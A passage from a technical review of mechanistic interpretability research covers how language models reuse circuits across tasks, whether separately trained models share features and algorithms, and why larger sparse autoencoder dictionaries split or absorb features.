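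These patches also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did when asked which month is twenty months after October, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. They represent the sum by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle 2πn/T, so 14 and 24 fall on the same point when T is 10. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate an even number and those with period 10 indicate a final digit of 2. Neurons with longer periods help distinguish 22 from 12 and 32. Ablating all 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The same method also picked out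 neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and almost all of them were among the 28.

In this case the model reuses the same neurons, coding of numbers and procedure. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition, and they haven't explained how the model converts 14 to February.

### Counting down

Researchers who choose which tasks to compare will find reuse only among those tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) instead started with one narrow task in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then searched ordinary text for other uses of the same mechanism.

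The task was to write a sentence with a set length and last word, as in "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". To find where the model stores the length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number. Suppose the numbers are 10 and 14, and both sentences start with the same nine words. The researchers would stop the 14-word sentence after the ninth word and patch in activations from the 10-word prompt, one layer at a time. If the logit of "telescope" then rose sharply, the patched activation was enough to make the model end the sentence early.

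The patch worked at the token "-word", which follows the number, from about layer 4 to layer 18. After layer 18, it had almost no effect, presumably because later positions had already received the length. Only three of that layer's 64 heads moved a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the new sentence. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, one from the middle, and one right at the end. Their combined output grew smoothly as the end approached, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. They identified these heads by the size of their outputs, which is weaker evidence than ablating the three would provide.

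Texts often have a predictable but unstated length. The researchers wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), each between backticks, followed by a third string. They then replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings. So the model stores the inferred length at the closing backticks.

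The countdown heads also encode stated and inferred lengths similarly. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the heads' keys for stated sentence lengths, random strings and DNA sequences. They matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope acts as a conversion rate, since some prompts measure length in words and others in characters. The heads' queries represent the current position in a matching way. Researchers had already found this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

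To find further uses, the researchers built probes from the attention output of layer 18. They averaged this output at positions a fixed distance, such as two words, from the end of the model's sentences, and subtracted the average at other positions. Such a probe should respond whenever something is about to end. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. A language model labelled the strongest responses, and the researchers selected the interesting ones by hand.

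The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in plain-text tables, cryptographic hashes and sequences of coin tosses. They also responded in haiku, which have a fixed number of syllables per line. Probably no one would have thought to compare all of these tasks. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the model counts down. A probe's response also doesn't prove that the countdown heads affect what the model writes there. Another example, a list of DNA sequences of equal length, inspired the experiment with repeated strings, which did test causation.

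### Steps in written reasoning

Lippl and colleagues looked for reuse on a much larger scale, using the clusters of activations they had found in Phi-4's written reasoning. They also studied a version of Phi-4 with extra training in reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

Some clusters appeared where the model compared or checked routes, for example, but eight of the 46 that the researchers labelled for this task reflected things like punctuation and layout rather than steps in an algorithm. To turn a cluster into a vector, they averaged each attention head's output over the cluster's tokens in 200 responses. They then averaged the results over the 35 of the model's 1,600 heads that had the strongest function-vector effects on simple tasks such as giving antonyms.

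The researchers injected six of these vectors into Phi-4 and measured six behaviours. When they tuned the layer and strength for each vector-behaviour pair, a relevant vector had the largest effect on each behaviour. But many vectors also changed behaviours other than their own. The nearest-neighbour vector increased the share of routes that always go to the closest city by 56%. With other settings, it also increased the number of routes by 72% and the number of comparison words by 126%.

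Lippl and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which each vector kept the settings best for its own behaviour. The table gives the percentage change from the baseline, with each vector's own behaviour in bold. A negative number in the third or fourth column means the model reached that step sooner.

| Vector | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of routes | Tokens before first distance sum | Tokens before final answer | Checking words | Comparison words |
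|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | **+56** | −4 | −35 | +6 | +40 | −22 |
| Generate a route | −41 | **+144** | −76 | +85 | −94 | −83 |
| Compute distance | −100 | −100 | **−87** | +38 | +36 | +79 |
| Give final answer | −100 | −95 | +284 | **−82** | −49 | −84 |
| Compare or verify | −100 | −96 | +266 | +86 | +569 | **+1,104** |
| Compare or verify (second cluster) | −100 | −98 | +280 | +77 | **+707** | +326 |

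Some of these side effects are natural, because a model that spends its response checking routes has less room to write new ones. Others may reflect the usual order of steps, since a model normally adds up a route's length after building it. Still, side effects this large make it hard to treat the vectors as separate building blocks.

The largest number in the table, for comparison words, is the least informative because the vector may simply make those words more likely. Lippl and colleagues rebuilt each vector using only the 100 output tokens it most favours. For comparison words, the rebuilt vector had a stronger effect than the original, an increase of more than 2,400%. For five of the behaviours, the rebuilt vector had a weaker effect, so those original vectors must contain more than a list of favoured words.

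They also tested whether vectors transfer between tasks. They extracted vectors from solutions to problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and injected them while Phi-4 was planning a route. The model wrote more routes, and more of them followed the nearest-neighbour rule. Any consistent effect is striking because the tasks have little in common. But the vectors' labels, such as planning the final answer, don't predict this one.

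A smaller experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers extracted vectors from a simple task of naming the first or last item in a path. When they injected one of these vectors just after the model wrote a route, the model became more likely to mention that route's first or last city.

If a model builds algorithms out of primitives, it must be able to combine them. Lippl and colleagues added a vector for finding the end of a path to a vector for choosing the item with the higher reward. The combined task was to choose which of two paths' end points had the higher reward. When they injected the sum into Llama-3-8B, the model did this task without examples in its prompt about as well as it normally did with them. The effect was weaker in both versions of Phi-4, so adding vectors is at best one of several ways models combine operations.

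### Two circuits for one task

Most comparisons between tasks assume that each task has one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenged this assumption using GPT-2 and the task of completing sentences with a name. They described a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and replaced the values carried by all other edges with zeros. After their program found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

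This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Both preferred the right name 100% of the time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On the other tasks the researchers tried, pairs of circuits overlapped by about 5% to 11%. The researchers also ran 20 searches on the name task without any penalty. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, only 20 appeared in all of them.

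Chen and colleagues attribute this to how a transformer adds up its components' contributions. A circuit passes their test if the contributions it keeps rank the right name above the wrong one. The 32,500 edges have vastly more subsets than anyone could check, and many subsets that share few edges add up to nearly the same result.

This explanation also suggests that the test is too easy. It only checks a choice between two names, which a subset of edges could get right without reproducing much of what the full model does. Chen and colleagues' results support this concern. When they used a different search method and scored circuits only on the task, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they instead scored circuits on how well they matched the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, that overlap rose to 34%, so the stricter requirement made the circuits more alike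 but not unique.

Cutting off the rest of the network also changes the inputs that a circuit's components receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects faithfulness, the usual measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's outputs. It compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. The paper also tested altered versions of known circuits. For the name task, the score favoured the worse of two altered circuits in 6.1% of pairs when signals from other prompts replaced the missing ones, and in 19.5% when zeros replaced them, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Two circuits with the same score can therefore differ in how well they describe the model.

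Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they find as meaningful, but see each as one of many partly redundant ways to do the task. They found a circuit of only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When they banned all three edges, their program couldn't find a good circuit for the task as a whole, but it succeeded when they searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

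### Several mechanisms for one task

GPT-2 small processes the two orders of the names differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped similar circuits. The circuits formed two clearly separated groups, one for each order.

The same mover head copies the answer in both groups, but it uses different information to find the right name. If the sentence begins "Tom and Anna" and Tom later gives something away, earlier heads mark Anna as the second item in a pair. If it begins "Anna and Tom", that cue would pick the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt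 instead.

They found a similar pattern across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how common such differences are. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and searched for circuits in three models. They then checked whether a circuit from one variant was still faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither. A one-way transfer may just mean that one variant's mechanism includes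 the other's, so the seven failures are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

The results varied a lot by task. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. Circuits for the name task did so in only three of 21. In another task, the prompt listed which object was in each of several boxes and asked about one of them. To a person, asking about the first item is the same task as asking about the eighth, but a circuit from Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first scored 0.93 on those questions and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

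A circuit can also score well while containing more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed plain sums with the questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits they had found for each task alone. But the circuit for sums scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit was largely two separate mechanisms. It shared 15% of its edges with only the circuit for sums and 55% with only the circuit for boxes.

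### Does reuse survive?

Another 28% of the edges in that mixed circuit belonged to both of the separate circuits, although neither circuit could perform the other's task. Shared components are therefore poor evidence of a shared algorithm, because they may only reflect a shared form of answer. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected answers to ordinary-language prompts. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might have been weighing evidence in both or just producing the answer.

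This kind of evidence is even weaker when a search could have returned many different circuits for each task, because the overlap between two tasks' circuits then depends partly on which ones it returned. Without the repair experiment, the 78% overlap between names and colours would be weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

Researchers can find a shared representation without identifying the right circuit, but finding it doesn't show how the model uses it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents the months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add them. A researcher who found only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

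The evidence for a shared algorithm is strongest when researchers move an intermediate value from one task to another and correctly predict the output. Feucht and colleagues did this with the full model running. Their result would stand even if someone found another set of edges that could answer questions about months. It shows that the model can use the same sum in both tasks, but it doesn't rule out other ways of getting the answer.

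The claim that models reuse algorithms therefore still holds for particular operations. As with induction, though, identifying an operation isn't enough to predict when it will fail. For sentences with two names, a researcher would also need to know which cues GPT-2 small uses for each order of the names.

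## Do separately trained models learn the same parts and algorithms?

Much of what researchers know about circuits in language models comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model. How far that knowledge helps with newer models depends on whether the universality hypothesis holds. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested that if the hypothesis were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

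If separately trained models share features or algorithms, researchers could reuse one catalogue of features or one library of primitives across many models. Models could share either without the other. For example, two models might both represent Texas, but when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, only one might use that representation to reach Austin, while the other recalls the answer directly.

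### One algorithm with different ingredients

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the hypothesis on tasks from group theory, where a list of possible solutions is known from mathematics. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 10 + 3 = 1. The paper's main example was S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A small network received two elements, a and b, and had to output their combination, ab.

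Mathematicians can represent a group by giving each element a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For the hours on a clock, these matrices are rotations. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations, and all its other representations are combinations of these.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Here c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, so if c is the right answer, ρ(ab) and ρ(c⁻¹) cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For example, adding 10 and 3 on a clock combines rotations of 300 and 90 degrees into one of 390, which is the same as 30. The right answer, 1, is a rotation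 of 30 degrees, so undoing it leaves no rotation and a trace of 2, while undoing the 60-degree rotation for the answer 2 leaves a trace of only 1.73.

In the network they studied most closely, two representations of S₅ explained about 85% of the variance in the logits. One is the sign, a single number that shows whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing everything else from the logits did no harm. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from treating all 120 answers as equally likely.

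Chughtai and colleagues then examined networks of two architectures on seven groups, and found the same algorithm in all of them. But the representations varied, even between networks with the same architecture and training data. Over 50 training runs on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and one never appeared; the number of representations also varied. They called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which networks share specific features and circuits. They still thought that a periodic table of features might exist for real tasks, with each model using some of its entries.

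Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the result, such as whether object 5 ends up in the first position. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when the fact is true of ab. There are 25 such facts for S₅, one for each object and position, and together they identify any rearrangement. (The rearrangements that satisfy one of these facts form what mathematicians call a coset.)

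Two careful teams could disagree about the same small network because their accounts rely on nearly the same representation. The 25 facts form a 5 × 5 grid of ones and zeros, and the standard representation is this grid with one redundant dimension removed. Finding the standard representation in a network's embeddings therefore supports both accounts. The accounts differ over whether the neurons multiply matrices or check facts. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

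Newer work suggests that the choice of ingredients is less arbitrary than Chughtai and colleagues thought. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the group alone which subspaces of the embedding space could support a full solution. For S₅, the two smallest each have 16 of the 120 dimensions. All 20 training runs favoured the same one, which is also the one used in the coset account. Confining a network's embeddings to this subspace from the start reduced the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. Random subspaces of the same size gave no such benefit.

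A small change to the initial embedding can reverse this preference. By chance, about 13% of a network's initial embedding, measured by squared length, lies in each of the two subspaces. When Jeong and colleagues raised the share in the less popular one to 15%, three runs out of ten switched to it, and at 18% all ten did. They don't know why networks normally favour the other subspace. The 20 finished networks had the same main component, the favoured subspace, but differed in what else they kept. The median network had about 90% of its embedding in that subspace, while eight had only 33–58% there and still solved the task.

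### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with any number of hours, seemed to provide a clearer counterexample to universality. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, placing each number *a* at (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and the whole number *k* sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of computing the sum from these coordinates.

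The clock algorithm, which Nanda and others had discovered earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and attention can provide it. The logit of each possible answer c is then proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that the midpoint falls in. This requires only absolute values, which an ordinary layer can easily compute. The logit becomes

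|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

This factor predicts that a pizza network using a single circle can't tell apart the sums of different pairs of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

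To find out what determines the algorithm, they trained networks with attention that ranged from constant to fully learned. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza, and the others tended to use the clock, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary fell at a higher proportion of learned attention. The two algorithms don't account for every solution, since only about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

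Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza aren't really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, the neurons for one circle narrow the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and the neurons for other circles narrow it further. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and the number of circles in trained clock, pizza and simpler networks grew in the same way.

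Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' published clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and examined all the first-layer neurons that belonged to one circle. The clock description predicts that the clock network's activations lie on the rim of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as the pizza description predicts. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in each network's activations. A network that received its two inputs side by side, without adding them, formed a doughnut shape that flattens into the same disc.

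This is good evidence that the two networks share their geometry at that layer. But Zhong and colleagues had also found that the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in the pizza network, and much less in the clock network. A shared disc doesn't explain this difference, and anyone predicting a network's mistakes needs to know about it.

Whether these networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A vague enough description would fit any network that solves the task, so finding that two networks share it would tell us little. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative because it predicts how many circles a network will learn.

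### Matching parts between language models

Nobody has a mathematical list of the possible solutions to predicting text, so researchers who compare language models first have to decide what counts as the same part. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five ways two components might correspond: they might do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, have similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. Researchers can't match attention heads by their number within a layer, because training could have produced the same head in any other slot of that layer.

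Trott tested two of these on previous-token heads, which supply the records that induction heads use. The test covered nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In almost every run, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network varied much more, especially between sizes. So a researcher could predict when a new Pythia model will develop such a head but would have to search for it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish that they do the same job in each model.

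Individual neurons can match too. Gurnee and others (2024) identified neurons that recur across training runs of GPT-2. Features are harder to compare, because a sparse autoencoder learns a separate dictionary for each model and nothing indicates in advance which latents correspond. Lan and others (2024) worked on measuring the similarity of whole feature spaces.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, avoided the matching problem by starting with a fixed list of programming concepts, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. Wilam compared two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it in different ways and kept only the neurons that were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the word "for" in comments or strings, where it doesn't start a loop. Wilam then measured the share of the loop's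 neurons that weren't also active on these other prompts.

The two models ranked the concepts similarly on this measure, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concepts stood out most in layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that models share content but organise it differently.

The rankings are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. Wilam attributes much of a concept's score to how ambiguous its keyword is, which is a property of Python or Rust that any competent model would reflect. Two models could both need more dedicated neurons for import statements than for loops, yet represent import statements quite differently.

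Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to use one model's circuits to find another's. They gave each of the 528 attention heads and MLP layers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model a score for its importance to a task. A learned matrix W then converted these scores into predictions for the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter version:

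ŝ = sW.

In the hardest test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. The predicted circuits had an average faithfulness score of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model.

Some of this success may not come from the smaller model's circuits, because W learns from the larger model's outputs and can pick up which of that model's components are generally important. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the smaller model's scores, the result on most tasks fell to about the level of the random matrix, but on a set of easy multiple-choice questions the result was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 using the real scores. Transfer was also weaker between models that differed more in size, and much weaker within the Qwen-2.5 family. These results support a partial correspondence between closely related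 models, but a catalogue for all models would need much more than that.

### The same countdown in Llama and Claude

The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which track how close a piece of text is to its expected end, are a more striking match because the other model comes from a different company. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama random strings of 5 to 49 characters and compared these heads' keys for each length with their queries for each position. Both sets of vectors lie along curves that line up. In two of the three heads, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the same length, so position 20 matches length 20. In the third, the match is skewed slightly towards longer lengths.

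Gurnee and others had found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it to decide where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The similarity between query and key even shows the same small irregularity, falling as the position moves away from the expected length and then rising slightly again.

Dunefsky and colleagues take this as evidence that the mechanism is universal across models. But they compared the patterns by appearance, without measuring how closely they match or moving anything from one model to the other. The irregularity is also a general effect of fitting a curve into fewer dimensions than it would ideally occupy, so any model that needs to store many lengths compactly might develop the same shape. That would make the shape easier to predict in a new model, but it also means that finding the shape is only weak evidence that the surrounding circuits are the same.

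### Verb endings in 29 languages

Universality also matters within a multilingual model, because a catalogue would be much longer if every language had its own circuits. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how six models from five families match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages. In Spanish, for example, "I eat" is "yo como" and "you eat" is "tú comes". The researchers ran a model on a prompt that ended in "yo" and replaced one attention head's output with its output from the same prompt ending in "tú". They then measured how far this moved the model towards "comes":

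recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_yo) / (Δ_tú − Δ_yo),

where Δ is the logit of the "comes" ending minus the logit of the "como" ending. A head that restored the whole difference on its own would score 1.

Doing this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in each language. Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps for two languages in the same model had an average correlation of 0.588. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 across different pairs of subjects. On a broader measure that also works for languages whose verbs don't change this way, the 24 languages were more similar to each other than to Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

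English is a useful test because its regular verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it". In all six models, the English maps resembled those of the 24 languages more closely when the English verb had to change. The sharing therefore seems to depend on whether the model has to perform the same grammatical task, not just on which languages are involved.

Gidi and colleagues also compared where the shared heads attend and found an average similarity of 0.928 between languages. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the average includes only heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages, and the comparison divides attention into only three categories: the pronoun, the basic form of the verb, and everything else. Important heads typically put more than two thirds of their attention on the last category, so high similarity is easy to achieve.

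The researchers found that six models each reuse heads across languages in a similar way, which is a kind of universality. But they did not compare heads between models, so the heads in one model might work quite differently from those in another.

### Do models converge as they grow?

Huh and others (2024) proposed a broader version of universality called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Trott points out that if this is right, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms.

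Trott's own experiment provides some evidence for this. When he compared Pythia models of different sizes, previous-token heads developed more similarly in the larger models. But the largest had only 410 million parameters, and these heads are so simple and useful that we would expect almost any transformer to learn them. Wilam's results suggest the opposite for mechanisms, since two capable models of nearly the same size represented the same concepts in very different layers.

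More fundamentally, similar representations don't imply similar algorithms. Two models have similar representations if they treat the same inputs as alike, regardless of how they use those representations. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use its circle of months to add, but another model could have an identical circle and add by moving around it. Comparing the circles wouldn't reveal this difference. So even if the hypothesis is entirely right about representations, the primitives view may still lack a shared library of algorithms.

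### Which view benefits?

Matches between individual units in different models lend little support to either view. Even when two models have attention heads that do the same job, you can't use a list of their positions in one model to find them in the other.

Shared features would help the catalogue view most. Each model has its own activation space, so two models can't literally share a direction, but both can have a direction for the same property. The ideal case is a network trained on S₅, because a researcher can start with a short, provably complete list of possible representations and check which ones the network uses. No list of language features is provably complete, so a feature missing from every model studied so far could still appear in the next one. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a catalogue to show that a new model will never deceive people.

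Shared geometry is useful to both views. If 45 different lengths lie along one curve, a catalogue can list them as a single family, and Olah hoped this kind of structure would make a long list manageable. Researchers looking for primitives can use a familiar shape as a clue to which algorithm to test for.

Shared algorithms matter most to the primitives view, and the best evidence for them is at a fairly abstract level of description. Llama and Claude both seem to compare the current position with the expected length, and many networks that do modular addition narrow down the sum on several circles. A library of algorithms could include both descriptions without listing any neurons.

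## Does a larger feature dictionary get closer to a model's real parts?

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features in superposition, and they choose the size of its dictionary before training. In practice, the entries keep changing as the dictionary grows. If a model has a definite set of features, a large enough dictionary should contain them all, and enlarging it further should change little.

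### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation x at one place in a model, such as the residual stream at layer 8, and tries to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries, which researchers call latents. First, an encoder calculates how strongly each latent is active:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then gives each latent i a direction dᵢ and adds these up in proportion to the latents' activity:

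x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + b_dec.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. Developers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Many newer designs, known as TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent activations for each input.

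Neither version measures whether the model uses a latent's direction or whether a person can understand it. Researchers hope that a description with few active latents will match the model's own features. A small example shows how such a description can fail to match them.

### Why nine latents beat six

Suppose a model sees coloured shapes. There are three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, and all six directions are at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is x = blue + square.

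An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape. A blue square then activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, for a total of 2, and the reconstruction is exact if b_dec is zero. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination. Its latent for blue squares has the direction (blue + square)/√2, which also has length 1, and reconstructs x exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the six-latent SAE and 0.14 for the nine-latent SAE.

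The encoder can easily separate the combinations. If the blue-square latent has encoder weights √2 (blue + square) and a bias of −√2, a blue square gives 2√2 − √2 = √2, while a blue circle gives √2 − √2 = 0.

So the list of combinations has the lower loss, although the model built its activations from colours and shapes. An SAE with only six latents is too small to represent every combination, so enlarging the dictionary makes the worse description possible. The problem grows quickly as attributes and values are added. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, 30 latents would describe every input at a penalty of 3λ, but 1,000 latents would do it at 1.73λ.

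*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) credits this example to a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Smith compares the growing dictionary to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers everything he sees but can't think in general terms. Funes invents a number system in which every number has its own unrelated name. The narrator objects that this is the opposite of a number system, because it has no rule for building large numbers out of small ones, but Funes can't understand the objection. A list of nine coloured shapes has the same defect. On the primitives view, it leaves out the operation of combining a colour with a shape.

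### Why general latents develop gaps

The same arithmetic explains absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific one already covers. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, represents "snake". The word "snake" has both, so two separate latents would be active at 1 each, for a total of 2. But if the second latent's direction is (starts with S + snake)/√2, that latent alone can rebuild the activation at 1.41. The first latent then does not fire on "snake", though it still fires on "sugar" and "seven".

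Absorption doesn't need a bigger dictionary. The word "snake" always starts with S, so a latent that combines "snake" with "starts with S" can completely replace the latent for "snake", and the dictionary still has two entries. A latent for blue squares would need a third entry, because blue and square can each occur without the other and so still need their own latents.

Chanin and others found this failure in real SAEs in 2024. According to the summary in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), latents for "starts with S" skipped particular words, and the problem got worse as dictionaries grew. Anyone who looked only at the words that activated such a latent would probably think it detected every word starting with S. A monitor built on it would miss the skipped words without warning.

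Zhang and colleagues themselves study the reverse outcome, which they also call absorption, where one general latent replaces the specific ones. In their model, "apple" and "pear" each consist of a shared "fruit" direction plus α times a direction of their own. The penalty is λ for every active latent. If k fruits are present, describing each one costs λk. Using only "fruit" costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, which is cheaper when

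λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The same model could therefore yield a dictionary with an entry for each fruit or just one entry for "fruit", depending on a number the researcher chose.

### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and others at Anthropic found that one of their SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing any file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, for digits and for encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. They still thought that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features. In 2024, Templeton and others, also at Anthropic, found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, which looks more like finding new features than splitting old ones.

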